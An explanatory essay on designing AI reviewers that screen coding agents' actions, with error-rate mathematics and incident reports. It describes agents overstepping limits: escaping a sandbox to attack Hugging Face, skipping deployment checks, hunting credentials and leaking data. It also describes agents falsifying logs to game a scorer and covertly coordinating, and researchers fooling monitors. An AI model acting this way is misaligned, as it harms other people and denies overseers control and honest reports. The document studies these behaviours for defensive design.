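# Adversarial reviewer design: building AI monitors that do not trust the agent they supervise

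## What an AI reviewer does and how its errors are counted

An AI reviewer is a language model that checks what another AI system, called an agent, is about to do and then allows or blocks it. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, and sending requests over a network. During 2026, several makers of coding tools began using reviewers to approve the agent's riskier actions, which users had been approving by hand, one at a time. An adversarial reviewer is designed on the assumption that the agent may try to get an unsafe action past it.

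Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads the source files, edits one and runs the tests, all inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it from reaching the rest of the system. The tests stop because a software library is missing, and the agent proposes a command to download it. The sandbox has no network access, so the command can only work outside it, and somebody has to approve or reject the command.

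OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two controls on Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox limits what the agent can access, typically to the current workspace with the network off, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. Users can adjust the sandbox's file and network limits, according to *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026). The question the user sees when the agent stops is called an approval prompt. Answering it well takes some attention, because the same program that downloads a library can also upload the user's private keys.

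### Approval fatigue

People are poor at reviewing as many permission requests as agents produce. A long task can raise dozens or hundreds of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate was almost the same for Amazon's coding tool Kiro. In a one-week sample, Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) found that Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions and that users approved 97.1% of the requests.

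A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 97% of proposed commands were harmless, a perfect approver would also approve 97% of them. Fatigue is the likelier explanation because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, but 3% of individual permission requests. This comparison is loose, since people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Anthropic has more direct evidence from a controlled experiment in which human testers approved most of the dangerous commands it showed them.

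Permission prompts also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules let the agent run any Python or Node program, and so do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts disabled. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sizeable minority of users among OpenAI's own staff who allowed every command beginning with "python".

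In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this happened most often when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or a reviewer. In these cases, the model tried to set up a temporary directory and, by an honest mistake, deleted the user's home directory instead.

### Three deployed reviewers

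An AI reviewer takes the user's place at the approval prompt. It is a separate model call, so the model trying to finish the task does not decide whether its own actions may run. Three systems place this call differently.

Anthropic released auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, at first as a research preview for Team plan customers, according to its announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, is the last step in a fixed order. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory, and sends nearly everything else, chiefly shell commands and network operations, to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the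 user. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions start in auto mode on every plan, but scripted runs and organisations with a health-privacy configuration still start in manual mode.

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Routine actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent asks to run a command outside the sandbox, edit files elsewhere, reach a blocked network address or open a new website, Codex sends the request to an AI reviewer instead of a person. This does not enlarge the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from inside the company, in which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went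 to Auto-review. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer path, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review is optional. In the ChatGPT desktop app, where it is also called "Approve for me", users have to enable it in the settings before they can select it, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide. OpenAI also lists it among the controls on its own long-running agents.

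The open-source agent goose gained an "adversary mode" on 31 March 2026. Neale (2026) writes in *Adversary Agent* that the mode was added because users tire of reading prompts and because agents trying hard to be helpful sometimes do harm by accident. It uses a second agent to protect the user from the first. The second agent checks each call to the tools that execute shell commands and automation scripts before the call runs, and users can add other tools to the list. The mode is off until the user creates a file of rules in plain language. According to goose's *Adversary Mode*, the call goes ahead if the reviewer fails, whereas Claude Code denies an action if its server returns no verdict. The goose safety guide lists the mode among the project's protections, along with a macOS sandbox for the desktop app.

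A reviewer's placement limits what it can catch. Auto-review cannot block a harmful edit inside the sandbox, and by default goose's reviewer never receives calls to tools that fetch web pages. Any error rate for these systems covers only the actions that reached the reviewer.

### Two assumptions about the agent

Suppose the agent in the opening example sends its download command with a note that the user approved this source earlier. A designer who makes the cooperative assumption treats the agent's account of its action as honest and complete, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the action, as described, is safe. Under the adversarial assumption, the agent may have chosen both the action and the note to get something unsafe approved. The reviewer therefore gives the claim of earlier approval no weight unless the user's own messages confirm it. A designer can adopt this assumption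 while expecting nearly every agent to be honest, just as an accounts department asks for receipts from employees it doesn't suspect.

Programmers also use "adversarial review" to mean code review by a reviewer instructed to hunt hard for bugs. Socket hosts a description of one such tool, which has three agents review a code change in parallel and go over one another's findings, then combines the results. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* describes a code reviewer that comments on proposed changes to a shared codebase and is separate from Codex's Auto-review feature. These reviewers look for faults in the work without needing to doubt the author's sincerity, and the author's explanation of a change normally helps them. An adversarial reviewer of actions has to question the agent's explanation as well.

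The two kinds of review also cover different things. Finished code doesn't show which commands the agent ran or which files it read, and people who review code carefully can be lax about reviewing actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) cites a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look.

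### Counting errors

A reviewer errs when it blocks a safe action or allows an unsafe one, and four measures describe how often it does so. In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 980 safe and 20 unsafe. The reviewer blocks 49 of the safe actions and 16 of the unsafe ones, 65 in total.

- The false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that the reviewer blocks, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Some papers call it the false-alarm rate.
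- The miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer allows, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Anthropic's name for it is the false-negative rate.
- Recall is one minus the miss rate, here 80%.
- Precision is the share of blocked actions that were in fact unsafe, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

The reviewer's precision is low, even though it stops only one safe action in twenty, because safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1. At that ratio, 5% of the safe actions is a larger number than 80% of the unsafe ones. If the same reviewer were given 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions, it would block 25 of the safe ones and 400 of the unsafe ones, for a precision of 94%. Precision measured on a test set full of attacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

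Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. The reviewer in the example decides 947 of the 1,000 cases correctly, but a reviewer that allowed everything would get 980 right.

Rates also depend on the denominator. The seven denials in OpenAI's snapshot are about 1% of the actions Auto-review examined and 0.07% of all the actions the agent took. Trębacz and colleagues report two approval rates on internal traffic, 99.1% for the requests that reached the reviewer and 99.93% overall. Neither converts exactly into a false-positive rate, because the researchers compared Auto-review's decisions with users' decisions. A user who approves by reflex will sometimes approve an unsafe action, and if the reviewer rightly denies it, the denial counts as a mistake.

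### Discrimination and threshold

When a developer changes a reviewer's instructions and recall goes up, the reviewer may have become better at telling unsafe actions from safe ones, or it may simply be blocking more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the reviewer tells unsafe actions from safe ones at any threshold. The threshold, called the criterion, c, is how much evidence of danger the reviewer needs before it blocks an action.

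The underlying model assumes that each action gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of danger. For safe actions, these amounts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). For unsafe actions, they follow a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The reviewer blocks any action whose evidence exceeds its threshold. Because the curves overlap, it blocks some safe actions and allows some unsafe ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′.

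Nobody observes the curves directly, but the error rates are enough to recover them. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the average, that has a share p of the curve below it. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Put the average for safe actions at 0 and the threshold at t. The share of safe actions above t is the false-positive rate, which gives z(false-positive rate) = −t. Unsafe actions have their average at d′, which gives z(recall) = d′ − t. Subtracting the first equation from the second removes t:

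d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

The criterion is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, t − d′/2, and the same two equations turn this into:

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-positive rate)]

A reviewer with a positive c leans towards allowing actions, and one with a negative c leans towards blocking them. When c is zero, the reviewer is as likely to allow an unsafe action as to block a safe one.

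The reviewer in the example has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49, and its c is −½ × (0.842 − 1.645), or about 0.40. Suppose its developer adds an instruction to be more suspicious, and recall rises to 95% while the false-positive rate rises to 20%. The table compares this reviewer with a third one that reaches the same recall in a different way.

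| Reviewer | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c | Unsafe actions allowed (of 20) | Safe actions blocked (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 4 | 49 |
| With the suspicious instruction | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 | 1 | 196 |
| With better discrimination | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0.00 | 1 | 49 |

The suspicious instruction did not change d′. It stopped three more unsafe actions but also 147 more safe ones, and precision fell from about 25% to 9%. Someone who looked only at recall would have seen an improvement from 80% to 95% and could not have distinguished the second reviewer from the third. The instruction may still be worth using where a single unsafe action would be a disaster. To get the third reviewer's results, though, the developer would have had to make the reviewer better at distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones.

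Real models show the same pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations that came with accounts of how an assistant had checked them. As the accounts became more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The accounts could do almost nothing to improve the detection of flawed recommendations, since the five models together already caught 99.3% of them without any account. Rates this close to 100% need care because z(1) is infinite, so Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction, adding a half to each count and one to each total before computing the rates.

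The formulas can also help interpret published figures that seem to point in opposite directions. Auto mode makes a quick first check and sends whatever that check flags to a slower second one. On its own, the first check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real overeager actions, which were meant to help the user but went beyond what the user had authorised. With both checks in place, Anthropic measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The first pair of figures gives a d′ of about 2.9 and a c of about −0.07, and the second gives a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of about 0.85. By these estimates, the full system is better at telling the two kinds of action apart and also requires more evidence before it blocks. The estimates are rough because the false-positive rate comes from 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff, while the miss rate comes from a separate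 set of only 52, where a single action changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

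## Why assume the agent may try to get unsafe actions approved

Auto mode's reviewer missed 17% of the overeager actions in a test where the agents were trying to solve their users' problems. Its miss rate may be different against an agent that chooses its actions and words to get the reviewer's approval. Most agents in ordinary use appear to be cooperative, so a designer needs a reason to plan for one that isn't.

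### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's account of auto mode gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and, for example, use a credential it happened to find. It may make an honest mistake, such as deleting a database that other people depend on because it thinks the database is a test copy. An attacker may redirect the agent through prompt injection, by planting instructions in a file, web page or other content the agent reads. Finally, the model may be misaligned, which usually means that it pursues a goal of its own.

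Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, and the examples it gives from the log are all cases of overeagerness. One agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database.

According to Anthropic, the defence is to block the action, whichever of the four causes is behind it. Suppose an agent proposes to upload a file of passwords to an outside server. It may have decided that the file would help with debugging, mistaken the server for an internal one, or followed instructions on a web page. It may also have a use of its own for the passwords. In every case the upload would send the passwords outside the company, so the reviewer does not have to work out the cause, which the command alone would rarely reveal.

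The cause of an unsafe action affects how much the agent's explanation is worth as evidence. An agent that mistakes an external server for an internal one will sincerely say that the upload is internal. An overeager agent will argue just as sincerely, and perhaps persuasively, that the user would want the upload. After a prompt injection, the explanation may come from the attacker, and a misaligned model may invent one. A reviewer that relies on the explanation can therefore approve an unsafe action even when the agent is honest.

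### The argument for the adversarial assumption

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. In two cases adapted from Anthropic's log, agents treated other kinds of boundary this way. In one, a deployment command failed an automatic check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. In the other, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens.

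Neither agent needed any ill will to do this. A useful coding agent has to try another way when it gets an error message, as a programmer would, and it may treat a refusal from the reviewer like any other error. To guard against this, Anthropic sends each denial with an instruction not to work around the block, and OpenAI monitors for agents that try to game Auto-review.

The agent also writes much of what the reviewer reads. It writes the command and any explanation, and it may have written the script that the command runs and chosen the file names. Auto mode removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision, but the reviewer still reads commands that the agent wrote. When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instructions can appear where the reviewer expects the user's words, which makes the task look fully authorised. Anthropic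 therefore also reviews the delegation itself, while the reviewer can still tell that it was the agent's own choice.

A reviewer's error rate depends on the actions in the test. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. Auto-review caught 99.3% of artificial prompt-injection cases in a test of three kinds of attack, and 90.2% when OpenAI counted every kind. It allowed most of the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed (Trębacz et al.). The testers chose these cases, but an agent under pressure to get an action approved chooses its own actions and has a reason to prefer those the reviewer misses.

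The bell curves of signal detection theory show how large the effect can be. For the original reviewer in the invented example, the threshold was 1.645 standard deviations above the average for safe actions, and the average for unsafe actions was at 2.49. Suppose an agent arranges its unsafe actions to give less evidence of danger, which lowers their average to 1.0. Recall, the share of unsafe actions above the threshold, then falls from 80% to 26%. The false-positive rate stays at 5% because the safe actions have not changed, so a developer who watched only for complaints about blocked work would not notice the drop in recall.

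### Completeness and soundness

Theoretical computer science has an exact way to describe a check that must withstand someone trying to cheat it. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proof systems, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier to convince it that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier cannot trust it. The verifier has limited computing power and always follows the rules. Such a system needs two properties:

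- Completeness: if the statement is true, a prover that follows the protocol can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, whatever it does, except with some small probability.

In a well-known illustration, a prover tells a colour-blind verifier that two balls, which look identical to her, have different colours. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, an honest prover answers correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). This limit holds however clever the prover is, because identical balls look the same whether or not they were swapped.

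Completeness is a promise about the honest prover only, while soundness has to hold for every prover. Applied to an AI reviewer, they become two error rates:

completeness error = the false-positive rate when a cooperative agent proposes the actions

soundness error = the highest miss rate over all the ways an agent could behave

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of unsafe actions it allows, and it depends on how the agent behaves. The soundness error is the highest miss rate across all the ways the agent could behave. A test measures the miss rate for one kind of behaviour or averages it over several. Since an average cannot exceed the maximum, the measured rate is a lower limit on the soundness error, never an upper limit, apart from sampling error.

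Suppose an agent could write ten different commands that leak a confidential file, and the reviewer blocks all but one. An agent that picks at random leaks the file 10% of the time, but one that has learned to pick the allowed command leaks it every time. Testing the reviewer on random picks would give a miss rate of 10%, even though its soundness error (its miss rate against the agent's best choice) is 100%.

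Completeness requires the reviewer to approve safe actions, so the designer can't prevent unsafe approvals by blocking everything. But it protects only agents that follow the protocol, so the designer can make writing scripts clearly part of that protocol. The reviewer can then block a script that is too scrambled to understand, because a cooperative agent can usually write the same script plainly. If the blocked script was safe, the agent can rewrite it and resubmit.

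Unlike the verifier in the ball game, no AI reviewer has a proven bound on its soundness error. The ball game's bound follows from a coin that the prover cannot see, and nobody has a comparable argument about how a language model responds to every possible text. Testing can only show that the error is at least as high as in the worst case found. At OpenAI, people and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands that the user had not approved. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

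Repetition also helps a verifier more than it helps a reviewer. Each extra round of the ball game halves a cheat's chances, because the verifier tosses the coin again. A model that misjudges a command once may well misjudge it the same way again, and an agent that can retry after each refusal gets more chances to get an action approved. Whether an action is unsafe also often depends on what the user meant to permit, whereas the truth of a mathematical statement doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

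In one respect the theory is too pessimistic, because real agents do not have unlimited computing power. What matters in practice is a reviewer's highest miss rate over behaviours that its agent could actually find and carry out. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) shows that this rate can be far below the theoretical worst case. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a researcher take the place of an AI model inside Anthropic, and the researcher fooled or disabled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An AI agent does much of its planning in text that a monitor can read, and METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for current models.

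### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, in which each had to exploit a software flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some may have had no solution. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. They went on to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's servers.

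OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They had already found a way to work out the answers, but they believed that OpenAI's automated scorer would read the record of their work to check how they had got them, which it did not do. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

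OpenAI traced some of this pressure to finish the task back to training. In one training exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no function for setting it. The agent explored its environment, found that it had administrator rights and used them to change the time, for which it was rewarded. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, such out-of-scope probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the main model.

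The agents also tried to control what their judge would read. At least 20% of the agents in the outside researchers' dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both investigations found that the target was the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is only partly reassuring for the designer of an AI reviewer, because the reviewer is also an automated judge that can block the agent from reaching its goal.

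An agent about to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and went ahead, though no person had approved anything. A reviewer that accepted the agent's claim of authorisation would have made the same mistake.

None of Anthropic's four causes fully explains these events on its own. They began with agents persisting at tasks they could not solve. Messages from other agents then redirected some of them, much as a prompt injection would, and some stopped working on their own tasks and pursued access and credentials for the group. A reviewer could have blocked a command aimed at another company's servers without knowing which cause was at work.

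Auto-review was not running during the test. OpenAI later applied it to the records of some of the runs and found, in preliminary experiments, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This result is encouraging, but the agents chose those actions without having to get past Auto-review. The experiments don't show what the same agents would have tried after Auto-review refused a few of their actions.

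OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that combined impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol took part. In a test built afterwards, running the model with the instructions and software of OpenAI's deployed products could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents refused to join, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". But Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in.

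### Objections

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing models pursue goals of their own in practice. It tuned auto mode's reviewer to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific examples of those. A designer might conclude that deceptive agents are not a current problem, and that planning for them would take attention away from problems people already have.

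One reason is that the adversary may be someone other than the model. Whoever plants a prompt injection is trying to get a harmful action approved, and the agent carrying it out may be a well-behaved model that has read a web page containing the injection. Although Anthropic tuned its reviewer to catch overeagerness, it withholds the agent's explanations and the content the agent has read from the reviewer, treating both as potentially adversarial.

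Later evidence has also made the March statement harder to rely on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, so an honest mistake is a plausible explanation. According to a critic's list summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sent the US Congress a letter attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to "misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back.

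In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a misconfigured connection cannot explain this case. This does not prove that the model had a goal of its own. Serious cases also appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of which it filtered out automatically because they showed no sign of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

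How reassuring this is depends on why the harm has been limited so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agrees, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. It attributes this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training.

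The reviewers also judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples in the unpublished internal version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on that version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about why the risk is low, an AI reviewer that works only with sincere agents will become less adequate as models become more capable, even if the models' intentions stay the same.

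Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI warn that Auto-review is not a safeguard against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. They are right, and adversarial design does not remove either problem.

Distrusting the agent is still useful, though, because a reviewer can see an action such as uploading passwords to an unknown server even when the agent hides its motive. Anthropic points out that its reviewer can stop a model with concealed intentions if the action itself breaks a rule. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning can catch some of the cases where the action looks harmless but the reasoning reveals the plan. OpenAI recommends using such monitors alongside Auto-review. METR's exercise inside Anthropic supports combining the two,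 since access to the researcher's notes would have exposed what the existing monitors missed.

The most practical objection is that a suspicious reviewer blocks some legitimate work. This can also reduce safety, because users who tire of interruptions may turn the reviewer off, and every false positive makes that more likely. How much harm this does depends on what exactly the designer tells the reviewer to be suspicious of.

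### Assuming hostility without believing in it

A reviewer should weigh evidence differently if it assumes that an agent might be hostile than if it believes that the agent is hostile. In the earlier example, safe actions outnumbered unsafe ones by 49 to 1. Suppose the agent attaches a note saying that the user has already approved an action. If agents are sincere, a safe action might be ten times as likely as an unsafe one to carry such a note. The reviewer should then multiply the odds that the action is safe by ten, from 49 to 1 to 490 to 1.

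An agent that chooses its words to win approval would write the note whether or not it was true. The note would then appear equally often with safe and unsafe actions, so the odds would stay at 49 to 1. The reviewer should ignore the note and judge the action as it would have without one.

Believing that the agent is hostile changes the starting odds instead. If the reviewer starts at 1 to 1, it will block more unsafe actions, but also many harmless ones, including commands that came with no explanation. In signal detection terms, it has lowered its threshold for blocking any action. It would take experiments to find out how much real models confuse the two attitudes when their instructions sound suspicious.

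A reviewer's instructions can allow for an agent that tries to get unsafe actions approved without describing the agent as malicious, which invites the reviewer to see danger in ordinary work. For example, they can tell the reviewer to disregard any claim of approval that the user's own messages do not confirm. An honest agent loses nothing under this instruction if the user approved the action in writing, because the reviewer can find the approval. But users who gave their approval somewhere the reviewer cannot see, such as in an earlier session or a conversation with a colleague, have to give it again.

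## Deciding which actions the reviewer must catch

Besides telling the reviewer to distrust the agent, the designer needs to give it a list of unsafe actions specific enough to check proposed commands against. In March 2026, Anthropic described more than twenty default block rules for auto mode, in four groups. The table compares them with the shorter lists for OpenAI's Auto-review and goose's adversary mode.

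| Anthropic's group | Examples from Anthropic | OpenAI | goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy or exfiltrate | Overwriting a repository's history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside | Destructive actions that risk irreversible damage; sending private data or secrets to untrusted destinations | Destruction beyond the project; sending data to unknown addresses |
| Degrade security | Disabling logging, installing keys that keep access open, changing the agent's own permissions | Broad or persistent weakening of security | Gaining extra privileges unnecessarily |
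| Cross trust boundaries | Running code from outside repositories, searching credential stores, sending data to a service the user never specified | Probing for credentials, tokens or cookies | Running untrusted remote scripts, malware or obfuscated code |
| Bypass review or affect others | Running production deployments, changing shared resources or jobs the agent did not create | No separate entry | No separate entry |

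All three lists cover destruction and leaks. Only Anthropic's has a group for skipping review and interfering with other people's work, although some of those actions would count as destructive under the other two. OpenAI's list summarises a longer policy. Trębacz and colleagues also include running untrusted code and obeying planted instructions that conflict with the user's. Unlike Anthropic's rules, the goose project's sample rules favour allowing calls, describing most as fine, with an instruction to "err on the side of ALLOW".

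Anthropic's list has since grown to more than forty entries, according to the company's current documentation. Many are narrow, such as deleting files from a shared temporary directory by pattern instead of by name, or posting a comment that makes an automated system deploy software. But Anthropic has also relaxed the list. In March it gave pushing directly to a repository's main branch as an example of bypassing review. The current defaults allow a push to any branch of the repository in use, unless the branch's name marks it as a deployment branch or the pushed content breaks another rule.

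Several of these rules depend on what counts as external. By default, Claude Code's reviewer trusts only the working directory and the remote copies of the repository that the user had set up before the session began. Everything else is external until someone lists it as trusted, so the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Anthropic ships one unconditional block rule, which is against data exfiltration. The user can override the other block rules in conversation by describing the exact action.

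### Destroying work and leaking data

In August 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents from inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A reviewer that trusts the agent would treat the second site as a solution, because the user wanted the report uploaded and the site would accept it. A reviewer that does not trust the agent checks who would be able to read the report and whether the user chose those readers. The internal drive suggests that the user meant the report for colleagues. Auto mode blocked the action and asked the user what to do next.

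In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by writing a command to post it as a GitHub Gist, a page for sharing code. The agent may have believed the script contained nothing confidential, and a trusting reviewer would have accepted that. But the user decides what is confidential, and deleting the page would not remove copies others had made. Anthropic's defaults now treat public paste sites as external until the user names one as trusted.

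The second August incident would have destroyed work. Late in a long session, an agent tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods, the small units into which a computing cluster divides its work. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic does not give the agent's reason. A trusting reviewer could accept almost any plausible reason, such as clearing stalled processes, which engineers do every day. An adversarial reviewer would check which of the processes the agent had started and what their owners would lose if the agent had guessed wrong.

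A milder case shows how much scale matters. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose shell commands kept hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a single pod. The command timed out, and OpenAI classed the incident as low severity. The other agent's fix was similarly blunt but targeted two thousand pods. A rule that banned killing processes would not distinguish between the two cases, and would also block an agent from stopping a test server it had just started.

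### Weakening security and crossing trust boundaries

In the third August incident, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. A reviewer that only checks whether the action meets the request would approve it, because the role does let its holder read the bills. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to compare the request with everything the role permits. The danger also outlasts the task, because anyone who later holds or steals that access can change or delete anything in the account.

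The agent mentioned earlier responded to a login error by searching for other access tokens. A distrustful reviewer would check whose tokens they are and why their owners created them, because a token that works may still belong to a different task or to another person. A trusting reviewer would have little reason to object, because the agent did no damage, could already read the files and changed none of them, and the user presumably wanted the task finished.

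The best time to intervene is also while the agent is searching for credentials, because once it has a working token, its next request may look like any other authenticated request. OpenAI lists probing for credentials as a separate class from sending them anywhere. Banning all use of credentials would make many coding tasks impossible, so under Anthropic's default rules an agent may read a project's own credentials file and send each credential to the service it belongs to, but may not go through credential stores to see what works.

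### Bypassing review and affecting other people

A user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. The user had asked for a cancellation but never named that job, which might have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's reviewer blocks such a guess. The current defaults do let an agent delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, because its earlier commands establish which jobs are its own.

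In the earlier deployment case, an automatic check failed and the agent retried the deployment without it. Such checks sometimes fail when nothing is wrong, and a trusting reviewer would probably accept the agent's explanation that this had happened. An adversarial reviewer asks who has the authority to waive the check. On shared infrastructure, the check protects everyone who depends on the system, and a user's request for a deployment does not include permission to skip it.

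Some users let auto mode approve fewer actions than the default allows. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, including email. An engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro goes back to approving actions by hand when the agent reviews colleagues' code. These actions need not destroy or leak anything, but the agent would be speaking to a colleague in the user's name, and an apology does not fully undo a bad message.

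### Why reasonable steps can be unsafe

As far as anyone can tell, every agent in these cases was solving a problem. Agents tried another site when an upload failed and looked for another token when a login failed. Anthropic notes that overeager behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving, with no hostile reasoning to find.

An action can be at fault in three ways: it affects too much, nobody can undo it, or nobody permitted it. These faults often occur together, but a reviewer has to check for each separately because an action can have just one. An administrator can revoke an excessive cloud role within minutes, but until then the role gives access to the entire account. A wrongly cancelled job affects perhaps one person, who may lose days of computation. The credential search affects almost nothing and leaves nothing to undo, so its only fault is that nobody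 permitted it.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a definition that covers all of these cases. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if

action ∉ A, and (it changes something, or it reads from a sensitive location).

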